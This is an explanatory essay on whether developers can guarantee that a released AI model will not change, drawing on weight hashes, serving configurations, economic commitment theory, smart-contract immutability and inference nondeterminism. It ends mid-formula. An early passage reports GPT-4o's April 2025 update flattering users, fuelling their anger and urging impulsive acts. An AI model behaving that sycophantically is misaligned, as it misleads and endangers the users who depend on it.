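# Can an AI developer prove that a released model will never change?

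## What it would mean to promise that a model will not change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one over the internet, on machines that the developer or a cloud company runs. The developer can alter it at any time after release by training it further, rewriting the instructions that accompany every question, or moving it to cheaper hardware. Some developers therefore promise that a particular model will stay as it is. How far the promise can be trusted depends on whether outsiders can confirm that the developer has kept it, and on what would stop the developer from breaking it.

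In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, without changing the model's name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

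Within a week, the same name had referred to the old model, a new model, the new model under different instructions, and the old model again. Users could not tell from the name which of these they were using. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. OpenAI had not broken a promise to keep the model unchanged, since it openly keeps updating the models in ChatGPT and had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year.

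### What a hosted model consists of

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that it acquires in training. Its architecture is the arithmetic that combines those numbers with an input, and the two together define the model. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. OpenAI says that in the later stages it first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then has the model write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes this helped cause the model's flattery.

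After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. The system running the model reads that file to answer questions but doesn't write to it, so conversations don't change the weights. If a hosted model starts to behave differently, somebody has replaced the file or changed another part of the system that runs it.

A model's weights are one part of the service that answers a user. A question arrives at an endpoint, the network address of the service, and a router sends it to one of many machines. Software there places the system prompt before the user's words, and may add documents from a search or offer the model tools such as a calculator. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, may modify the main ones. The hardware does the arithmetic at a chosen numerical precision, and filters may block the question or the answer. All of these parts except the main weights make up the serving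 configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis stress that a service assembles the parts anew for each request, and that providers update them on separate schedules, often without changing the model's public name.

One setting is enough to show how far the serving configuration can shift an answer. For each candidate next word *i*, the model computes a score *z*ᵢ. The service then picks a word at random, with probabilities given by a formula that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out:

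P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

T, the "temperature", is a number that the provider or the user chooses. If two candidate words have scores of 2 and 1, the service picks the higher-scoring word about 73% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% of the time at T = 0.5. The weights are identical in both cases.

A hash is a short value that a standard procedure computes from a file's contents. It is infeasible to find a different file with the same hash. SHA-256, a common procedure, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing a single weight among billions would change the hash just as completely. A developer can also publish the hash and keep the file secret. This is called a weight commitment, and it ties the developer to one exact set of weights without revealing them.

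Software engineers already use hashes to identify exact versions. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of Git, which most programmers use to store successive versions of their code. A branch name in Git is designed to move to newer work. A tag is meant to stay where it is, but people can move or delete it. A commit hash can refer to only one version, because Git computes it from the content. The name of a hosted model works like a branch or, at best, like a tag. Even if the developer publishes a hash of the weights, a user of a hosted service can't check whether the service is running those weights, because the user doesn't have the file needed to compute the hash.

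### Four promises in one sentence

"This model will not change" can mean that the model's file will stay the same, that a name will keep pointing to that file, that nothing around the file will change, or that people will still be able to use the model. Developers make these promises separately, and different people depend on each.

The promise about the file is the easiest to give. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could bring old models back. It did not promise to keep serving those models, and it still retires them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives that model's retirement date as 5 January 2026, two months after Anthropic promised to preserve weights.

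A developer can also promise that a model's name will always refer to the same file. Providers do this with dated snapshots, which are model names that include a date or version and are meant to refer permanently to one model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the weights fixed for the lifetime of each model ID and releasing any update under a new one. The names can still mislead. The short name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, refers to one fixed model. Businesses rely on this promise most, because a different model under the same name could break software they tested with the original. Scientists who cite a model by name need it too. If a later team fails to reproduce a result and the model may have changed, nobody can tell whether the original claim was wrong,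 the method differed, or the team tested a different model.

Few providers promise that nothing around the weights will change. Anthropic says that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under a fixed ID, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI makes a broader offer, saying that snapshots let customers lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Fixed weights alone cannot guarantee this consistency. With its Sunday-night edit in April 2025, OpenAI tried to change GPT-4o's behaviour before it had replaced the weights. Not every such change begins as a company decision. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the model that xAI runs on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Ristea and Mavroudis, who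 tracked several OpenAI models in 2026, found that the identifiers OpenAI attaches to its serving setup kept changing even under dated model names.

Auditors and regulators need this stricter promise because they examine a working system, including its filters and prompts. An auditor may test a model before release and certify that it meets some safety standard. The certificate is useful to the public only if the released system is the one the auditor tested, and only until that system changes. A provider can also serve different configurations to different regions, account types or test groups at the same time, so the promise has to cover every user as well as every date.

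Keeping a model available is a separate promise from keeping it unchanged. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI told customers that the GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025 would shut down on 11 December 2026, so that "locked" version will have lasted sixteen months. A retired model has not changed, but a hospital or government office that built a service on it must move to a different one and test everything again. Private users can lose something too, since Anthropic acknowledges that some people find a particular model especially useful or compelling even when newer ones are more capable.

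### Why a sincere promise can fail

A developer may sincerely promise that a model will not change and still have reason to break that promise later. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and their usual remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement that either prevents people from breaking a promise or leaves them worse off if they do.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a man who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than $20,000 in total. The bet works because the seller can see it and the buyer cannot undo it. Schelling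 also noted that the seller could weaken this commitment by paying the third party to release the buyer.

A promise needs a means of enforcement whenever one side could gain by breaking it. Schelling notes that company law gives corporations the "right" to be sued. This right benefits the corporation, because a firm that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract if no one could hold it to its promises.

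In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why even a well-meaning decision-maker may need to be bound in advance. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it won't build dams there. People build anyway because they expect that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them, and they are right. The plan that was best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem now known as time inconsistency. In Kydland and Prescott's account, this happens even though the government weighs the whole future correctly at every step.

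They locate the fault in one missing term. Call the later decision π₂, what other people do before it x₁, what they do after it x₂, and the goal S. Someone who chooses π₂ only when the time comes treats x₁ as settled, and so leaves out of the calculation:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor measures how much people's expectations about the later decision change what they do beforehand. The factor in brackets measures how much that earlier behaviour matters to the goal. Deciding on the day is harmless only if one of the two is zero.

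An AI developer probably gains from being trusted not to change a model, and probably also gains from changing it once customers depend on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer earns 10 if customers build their products on a fixed model, and 4 if they distrust the developer and hold back. Once they have built, switching to a cheaper version saves 3 and loses 1 in business, so the developer switches and ends up with 12. Customers who foresee this never build, which leaves the developer with 4 instead of the 10 it would have earned by making a promise it could not break. If switching would lose more than 3 in business, the developer keeps its promise without being forced to, but this depends on detection, because customers can leave in protest only if they find out.

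Providers have an incentive to change a released model to make it cheaper to run. Anthropic reports that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Chauvin and colleagues say a provider might quietly switch to a quantised version, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, or to a lighter model at times of peak demand.

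Developers also have more respectable reasons to change a model. Users discover new jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, and the developer wants to block them. Developers' policies change too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 18 August 2026 the company revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and clarified, among other things, how they should relate to teenagers. A company that has just revised its rules will be reluctant to keep an old model running under the old ones.

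Governments may also insist that a model be changed, sometimes with good reason. After reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem. A binding promise never to alter Grok would have made the record clearer, but it would also have left the fault in place. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on Kydland and Prescott's work describes the same drawback in economic policy, where rules that are hard to change leave less room to respond to unexpected events.

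Even a developer that wants to be bound has to give outsiders something they can observe. Schelling argued that a reputation can back a promise only where other people can see whether the promise was kept. Where they can't, the parties have to tie the bargain to something visible, as when an employer pays a salesman by sales because effort is hard to measure. Customers of a hosted model face the same difficulty because they see its answers but never its weights. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, are the obvious precedent for a better arrangement because, in the simplest case, anyone can inspect their code and nobody, including the author, can edit it.

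## How contract code is fixed and how anyone can check it

Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs smart contracts, is a shared ledger. Thousands of independently operated computers, called nodes, each keep a copy. To publish a contract, a developer sends the network a transaction containing the program's bytecode, the machine-level form that nodes execute. The contract then has an address, storage for data such as who has paid in, and a balance of ether, Ethereum's currency. Anyone can run its functions by sending a transaction to that address.

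Consensys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019), an article from a firm that audits smart contracts, explains the appeal with a dubious offer. A stranger asks for 1 ether today and promises to send back 2 tomorrow. Nobody should accept. But suppose the stranger first puts 1 ether into a contract that takes a matching ether from one investor and, 24 hours later, lets only that investor withdraw both. The contract has no function that pays the stranger, so the investor no longer has to trust the stranger's word. Programmers describe such an arrangement as "trustless", and the argument for it has four premises:

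1. The contract's bytecode is public.
2. Nothing can alter that bytecode.
3. Every node executes exactly that bytecode.
4. A competent reader can tell what the bytecode does.

Users therefore do not need to trust the person who deployed the contract. This argument fails at its first step for a hosted AI model, because outsiders cannot see the model's weights. Even for contracts, several of the premises need qualifying.

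### Checking a contract

An investor can check the contract before sending any ether. The investor asks a node for the code at the contract's address, using the standard request eth_getCode, and the node returns the code as a string of hexadecimal digits. Investors who run their own node read the code from their own copy of the ledger. Those who rely on someone else's node can also request a proof that ties the code's hash to a recent block, so the node's operator can't easily pass off different code.

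Few people can read bytecode directly, so developers often publish the source code too, usually in a language called Solidity. A developer could publish one program and deploy another, so the investor compiles the published source with the same compiler version and settings the developer used, then compares the result with the bytecode from the blockchain. If the two match, the source accurately describes the contract.

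Small mismatches between the compiled source and the deployed bytecode can be harmless. The Solidity compiler normally adds a hash that depends on the source files, including comments, so editing a comment changes the last few bytes. Some contracts also fill in certain fixed values at deployment. Etherscan, a website for browsing Ethereum, compares the source with the bytecode and labels a contract "verified" if they match. The label means only that they match, so a verified contract can still be fraudulent.

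*Proxion* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 80% of Ethereum contracts are publicly available only as bytecode, so there is no public source code to compare with it. An expert can still work out what such a contract does from its low-level instructions, but this takes longer and mistakes are more likely.

The investor then looks for ways the contract's behaviour could change. Some contracts let an owner adjust a number, such as a fee or an interest rate. Salehi, Clark and Mannan (2022), in *Not so immutable*, point out that such adjustments can greatly change how people use a financial service, even though the code stays the same. Other contracts run code from a second contract through an instruction named DELEGATECALL. Nobody can replace the second contract's address if it is part of the bytecode, but somebody may be able to if it is in the contract's storage. Wang, He and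 colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, used this distinction to identify upgradeable contracts. If the address is in storage, the investor has to read it, check the code there in the same way, and find out which account can change it.

Leaving this step to a website is risky. Many contracts keep the address of their borrowed code in a standard storage location, where Etherscan looks for it. Wang and colleagues found a contract that puts a decoy address there and the real one elsewhere, so Etherscan shows visitors code that never runs. They counted 319 Ethereum contracts for which block explorers such as Etherscan displayed the wrong code.

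Even accurate source code can mislead a reader. Ethereum identifies each function by the first four bytes of a hash of its name and argument types, so two functions with different names can share an identifier. Chen and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this. In their example, the borrowed code contains free_ether_withdrawal(), which pays the caller 10 ether. The outer contract contains impl_LUsXCWD2AKCc(), which has the same identifier but takes the caller's tokens. A user who calls free_ether_withdrawal() runs the outer function instead. The researchers took about an hour and a half on an ordinary laptop to find another name with the same identifier as free_ether_withdrawal().

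### Changing the logic without changing the code

DELEGATECALL lets one contract run another contract's code, which can then read and write the first contract's storage and spend its ether. A proxy is a contract that does little except use DELEGATECALL to forward the calls it receives. Consensys Diligence rewrote its investment offer as a proxy to show the danger. In a simplified version, the stranger deploys a proxy at address P, which forwards calls to honest code at address A. Once an investor has paid in, the stranger deploys different code at address B and switches the proxy to it.

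| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Address the investor uses | P | P |
| Bytecode at P | Forward every call to the stored address | Forward every call to the stored address |
| Stored address | A | B |
| Who can take the 2 ether | The investor, after 24 hours | The stranger, immediately |

Nobody has edited any bytecode, and the code at P has the same hash before and after. Ethereum's official guide, *Upgrading smart contracts*, distinguishes upgradeability from mutability. That distinction is true of the bytecode, but the investor has still lost an ether. Paying out immediately would not remove the danger either, because, as Consensys Diligence notes, the owner could still try to get the new code in place before an investor's withdrawal goes through.

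Developers have also found a way to replace the code at an address outright. It relies on two instructions. SELFDESTRUCT originally deleted a contract's code and storage. CREATE2, which Ethereum introduced in February 2019, lets one contract (the "factory") deploy another at an address that anyone can calculate in advance:

address = last 20 bytes of H(0xff ‖ factory address ‖ salt ‖ H(initialisation code))

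H is a hash function, ‖ joins strings together, and the salt is a number that the factory chooses. The initialisation code is a short program that runs once and produces the contract's permanent bytecode. The formula includes a hash of this short program but not of the bytecode it produces, and Salehi and colleagues explain how a developer can exploit the difference:

1. The factory notes where program A is stored.
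2. It uses CREATE2 to run initialisation code that asks the factory for this location and copies whatever it finds there. Program A now sits at the calculated address, T.
3. The developer triggers SELFDESTRUCT in A, which empties T.
4. The developer points the factory to program B and repeats the deployment. The initialisation code hasn't changed, so the formula gives T again, and T now holds program B.

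Such contracts are called "metamorphic". Their main drawback, according to *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is that the deletion also erases stored data such as customers' balances. A user can rule out the trick by confirming that a contract cannot self-destruct or that its deployment did not involve CREATE2.

EIP-6780, a rule change that took effect in March 2024, closed most of this route. SELFDESTRUCT now deletes a contract only in the transaction that created it. After that, it sends the contract's ether elsewhere but leaves the code in place. A developer can still put new code at an address that was empty before the change, but can no longer empty the address of an established contract.

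The permanence of contract code therefore depends on the network's rules. A 2019 revision of those rules made metamorphic contracts possible, and a 2024 revision largely ended them. The 2024 revision also changed what SELFDESTRUCT does in contracts deployed years earlier, even though their code stayed the same.

### How many contracts can change

Estimates of the number of upgradeable contracts vary because researchers look for different things. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) searched for the code patterns and storage locations of well-known proxy designs. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) looked for contracts that had forwarded calls in real transactions. Chen and colleagues simulated a call to every contract, which also finds proxies that nobody has used yet. Li and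 colleagues searched bytecode for functions with typical upgrade names and combined the results with transaction records.

| Study | Ethereum contracts examined | Proxies | Upgradeable contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasse and colleagues | 44 million, in a 2024 paper | Not given here | 3% |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 50.8 million, all those deployed by 1 September 2022 | 14.2% | About 4.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 36 million still live in October 2023 | 54.2% | At most about 6% |
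| Li and colleagues | 60.3 million, in a 2024 paper | Not given here | About 0.15% |

About 89% of the proxies in the 54.2% figure are clones that their owners can't redirect, because their bytecode contains a permanent forwarding address. The remaining proxies, about 6% of live contracts, keep the address in storage. The estimate from Li and colleagues is far lower, apparently because they counted only contracts that they could place in a chain of successive versions. Loose methods can overcount. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) reports that about 70% of the contracts its authors first flagged as upgradeable proxies were false positives.

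Owners seldom use the power to upgrade. Chen and colleagues found that only 51,925 proxies, about 0.3%, had ever switched to new logic. Wang and colleagues report a rate of about 10%, but they started from contracts that had already borrowed code from more than one other contract and included a second blockchain, BNB Smart Chain.

A count of contracts is also a poor measure of how much money is exposed, because many contracts sit idle. Qasse and colleagues found that 90% of the contracts whose activity they analysed had recorded only one transaction, usually the one that created them. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that proxies are more active than other contracts, so the small share of contracts that are upgradeable probably accounts for a larger share of use.

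Users of an upgradeable contract need to know who can change it. Salehi and colleagues identified 8,225 distinct upgradeable proxies and traced who controlled them. About half were each controlled by a single ordinary account, so one person with one secret key could replace the entire program. Another 14% were controlled by wallets that require several people to sign.

Thieves try to steal these keys. Wang and colleagues collected 37 incidents with upgradeable contracts that together involved more than $400 million. In 14 of them, somebody inserted malicious code, usually after stealing a key. Radiant, a lending service, required several signatures but still lost about $58 million in October 2024 because the attackers had obtained several keys.

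### When the network overruled a contract

The best-known challenge to the idea that nodes simply execute the code came in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a contract on Ethereum, and its members pooled their ether and voted on how to spend it. The code had a flaw called reentrancy. When a member withdrew ether, the contract sent it before reducing the member's recorded balance. An attacker withdrew through their own contract, which responded to each payment by requesting another. The DAO still had the old balance on record, so it paid again. *USCSA* (2025), a paper on contract security, puts the theft at over $60 million.

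The nodes had executed the bytecode exactly as the DAO's developers wrote it. The source was public, yet many people had invested without seeing the danger, so it was wrong to assume that competent readers could tell what the code did.

The DAO's rules kept the attacker from moving the stolen ether for several weeks. Salehi and colleagues recount that the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, used this time to propose overriding the contract. In July 2016 most of the network switched to software that moved the ether to a new contract, from which the DAO's members could recover it. Operators who objected on principle kept running the old software, and their network survives as Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers are identical up to the split, but the theft was reversed only on the one that uses the new software.

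Nodes therefore execute a contract's code only as long as enough of their operators agree to. Overriding the code is much harder than upgrading a typical proxy, which requires only one signature from its owner. The override took a public campaign and the cooperation of many independent operators, and those who refused kept an unaltered version.

### The cost of a permanent mistake

Parity was a software company whose wallets let several people control ether jointly. To save money, Parity made each wallet a small contract that relied on one shared contract for most of its code. In July 2017 thieves took about $34 million because anyone could call the function that set a wallet's owner, even after it had already run.

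Parity replaced the shared contract, but nobody claimed ownership of the new one. In November 2017 somebody called its setup function, became its owner and triggered SELFDESTRUCT. Every wallet that depended on it kept its own bytecode and ether but now forwarded calls to an empty address. The wallets' bytecode contained that address, so their owners couldn't redirect the calls. Wang and colleagues put the loss at about $155 million. In 2018 developers proposed another change to Ethereum's rules to restore the shared contract, but the proposal did not win enough support.

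A user who had checked only their own wallet's bytecode would have correctly concluded that nobody could alter it. To discover the risk, they would also have had to check the shared contract whose code the wallet used. Under the 2024 rule, the shared contract would have kept its code, but a similar mistake elsewhere in that contract could still have been impossible to fix.

Defenders of upgradeable contracts argue that programmers make mistakes and some contracts hold hundreds of millions of dollars, so it seems reckless to give up the ability to fix them. Consensys Diligence counters that people use contracts because they don't trust the developer, so a contract that the developer can rewrite has lost its purpose. The firm adds that upgradeability usually doesn't help in practice and can itself cause bugs.

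In her doctoral thesis, *Immutable Yet Mutable* (2024), Qasse found that 38% of upgrades reduced vulnerabilities, while 62% either failed to fix existing ones or introduced new ones. SafeMoon, a cryptocurrency project, lost $8.9 million in March 2023 because of an error introduced in an upgrade, according to Trail of Bits' *Differential fuzz testing upgradeable smart contracts with Diffusc* (2023). Wang and colleagues found a misplaced exclamation mark in SafeMoon's new code that let everyone except authorised accounts create tokens.

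Wang and colleagues observe that attackers tend to find flaws in immutable contracts soon after deployment, while flaws from upgrades tend to appear in mature contracts that already hold a lot of money. Users have some reason to trust a contract that has survived for years without changing, and an upgrade removes part of that reason.

None of this settles the dispute, because the studies count the thefts that upgrades enabled but not those they prevented. The better choice also depends on the contract. The investment offer is a few dozen lines long and experts can examine it thoroughly, so a permanent version makes sense. A large lending service will almost certainly contain errors, and its users may reasonably fear those more than they fear the developer.

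### Giving users time to leave

A timelock is a compromise between the two positions. It is a contract that controls the upgrade function and delays upgrades. The developer submits the new code, the timelock publishes the request, and the change can take effect only after the delay. Users who dislike the new code can withdraw during this period, which developers call an exit window.

Consensys Diligence suggests a 48-hour delay between announcing new code and putting it into effect for its investment contract, which locks up money for 24 hours. An investor who pays in just before an announcement can withdraw a day later, a day before the new code takes effect. If the contract locked up money for 72 hours, that investor couldn't withdraw in time. The delay has to exceed the longest lock-up by enough time for people to notice the announcement and act on it. Users also need to check that the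 developer can't block withdrawals, shorten the delay without notice or upgrade the contract by some other route.

The waiting period also delays repairs. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw must publish the fix two days before it takes effect, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Some projects therefore let a small group pause the contract in an emergency, but then users have to trust that group.

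Other compromises limit what the developer can change. The investment contract could let the developer raise the payout but never lower it. Some proxies move users to new logic only if they opt in. Developers can also leave the old contract alone and publish the new version at a different address. Salehi and colleagues give the example of Uniswap, a currency exchange whose first two versions were still working at their original addresses after the third came out. Users then decide whether to move, but anyone who stays keeps the old version's flaws.

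### A contract that nobody could own

In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, an American appeals court, had to decide how the law treats a program that nobody can alter (Willett, 2024, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*). The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of contracts that hide where ether came from. For example, a user deposits 100 ether into a pool with many other people's deposits and later withdraws 100 ether to a different address. Law-abiding people use it for privacy. One plaintiff had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without drawing the attention of Russian hackers. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money.

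Tornado Cash's developers uploaded its contracts in 2019 and at first could still update the pools. By the court's account, they gave up that power in 2020 in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty contracts became immutable. The Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, and six users sued.

The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must have some control over it, such as the ability to keep others out. Nobody had that control over the immutable contracts, which kept working after the Treasury imposed sanctions. Even the North Korean hackers could withdraw their deposits. A lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine. Willett replied that a vending machine's owner can restock, unplug or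 destroy it, while the developers of Tornado Cash could do none of these things to the contracts. The court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling made a legal distinction between contracts that somebody can change and contracts that nobody can. It did not extend the same protection to Tornado Cash's mutable contracts, which the developers could still disconnect. The court also acknowledged that technology no one can control has drawbacks, and left it to Congress to update the law. Giving up control did not protect the developers from prosecution. By the time of the ruling, Dutch authorities had arrested one of them on money-laundering charges, and the United States had indicted two others.

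## What has to stay the same: weights, serving configuration or behaviour

A hosted model's behaviour, meaning the range of answers people get from it, depends on its serving configuration as well as its weights. Fixing the weights therefore guarantees less about behaviour than fixing a smart contract's bytecode and any outside code it runs, which nearly determines what the contract will do.

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to turn doctors' notes into letters for patients. Suppose also that the developer has published the hash of the weights file and lets a trusted inspector recompute it on the server at any time, which sets aside the problem of secret weights. The table lists eleven things that could happen to this service.

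| Change | Does the hash change? | Do the letters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the last bit of one weight | Yes | Almost never |
| Save the same numbers in another file format | Yes | No |
| Train the model further | Yes | Yes |
| Round the weights to fewer digits and save them | Yes | Often, mostly in small ways |
| Round the weights only while loading them | No | Often, mostly in small ways |
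| Add a line to the system prompt | No | Yes |
| Attach an adapter | No | Yes |
| Tighten a filter | No | Yes, where it blocks something |
| Alter the chat template | No | Yes, sometimes badly |
| Route some requests to a misconfigured machine | No | Yes, for those requests |
| Serve more users at once | No | Sometimes, mostly in wording |

A hash is too strict a test for some of these changes. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, flipping the last bit of a weight might change it from 0.01233 to 0.01239. One such change among billions of weights could alter a letter only where two candidate words had almost equal scores. Flipping the top bit of the same weight's exponent would multiply it by about 3 × 10³⁸ and probably turn the letters into nonsense. Either flip gives a completely different hash, so the inspector learns that something changed but not how much. The false alarm from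 a new file format is easier to avoid, because the developer can hash the numbers in an agreed order instead of the file.

For most of the table, though, the hash can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. One example is the chat template, the pattern of markers that software places around each message to show where the user's words end and the model's begin. A model trained with one template can perform poorly with another, even though the weights file is the same.

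### Changes that a hash would miss

In early 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that the model had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default for how long the model reasons. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to keep final answers to at most 100 words unless the task needed more.

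Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from that line of the prompt. When Anthropic later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop. Developers who called the same models directly, without Claude Code, saw none of these problems. An inspector checking the hash would have found that it matched throughout.

Faults in routing and hardware can have similar effects. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults at Anthropic in summer 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some outputs. A bug in a compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, so users' reports pointed to no single cause.

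A server can also change a model slightly by loading its weights in a different number format. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but FP16 keeps more digits and BF16 covers a wider range. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same published weights in both formats on the same hardware. Across six models, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the task.

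The developer could also publish a hash of the serving configuration, and some processors can measure the software they load. The inspector would then notice a new system prompt, but also every security patch to the server's software. If the system prompt contained the date, the hash would change every day. The inspector would have to ask the developer which changes were harmless and again trust the answer.

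### Why the same weights can give different answers

Serving more users at once may be the strangest entry in the table, because nobody has altered the model or its settings. The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits and round after every addition, so the result can depend on which numbers they add first. In the 64-bit arithmetic that most programming languages use:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

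0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The discrepancy is tiny here, but language models usually run on much coarser numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a format in which the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078125. Starting with 1 and adding them one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is too small to change the total on its own.

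*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how other people's requests affect the order of addition. A server processes requests in batches to use its chips efficiently. On each chip, small programs called kernels divide the arithmetic among many cores. With a large batch, each core can work through whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split one long sum among several cores and add their subtotals at the end. The number of people using the service therefore affects the size of the batch, which in turn affects how the numbers are grouped for addition.

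Yuan and colleagues blame the unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish for a model's different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly a mistake. It multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. The kernels that a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on the order in which threads finish. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. A user can't arrange that, because the set includes other users' requests.

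A difference in the last digit usually has no effect on the text, but it matters when the two most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) have nearly equal scores. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the two answers can go on to differ completely. Du and colleagues examined 59 maths problems on which a small model's BF16 and FP16 answers diverged. In 30 of them, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the answers split.

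At temperature 0, the service always picks the highest-scoring token, which removes deliberate randomness but not this effect. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that benchmarks, regression tests and systems in which one model grades another commonly rely on the assumption that temperature 0 makes a model repeatable.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab tested that assumption on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", which are both correct because Queens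 is part of New York City.

The company then replaced the kernels with "batch-invariant" ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement to one kernel.

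vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now offer modes based on this approach. Operators have had good reason to leave them off. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one user in a batch asks for a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, and in one test the server's output fell by 56%. It suggests that the cost may be why operators mostly use such modes for debugging and verification.

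Newer methods add much less delay. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results vary because the serving software chooses a different kernel, or different settings for it, as the batch changes. Their system fixes those choices before the service starts. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the response time.

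Cost is therefore a weaker excuse than it was in 2025, but repeatable answers still require more than fixed weights. Xin and colleagues write the output *y* as

*y* = F(*x*, *s*; M, D, T; B)

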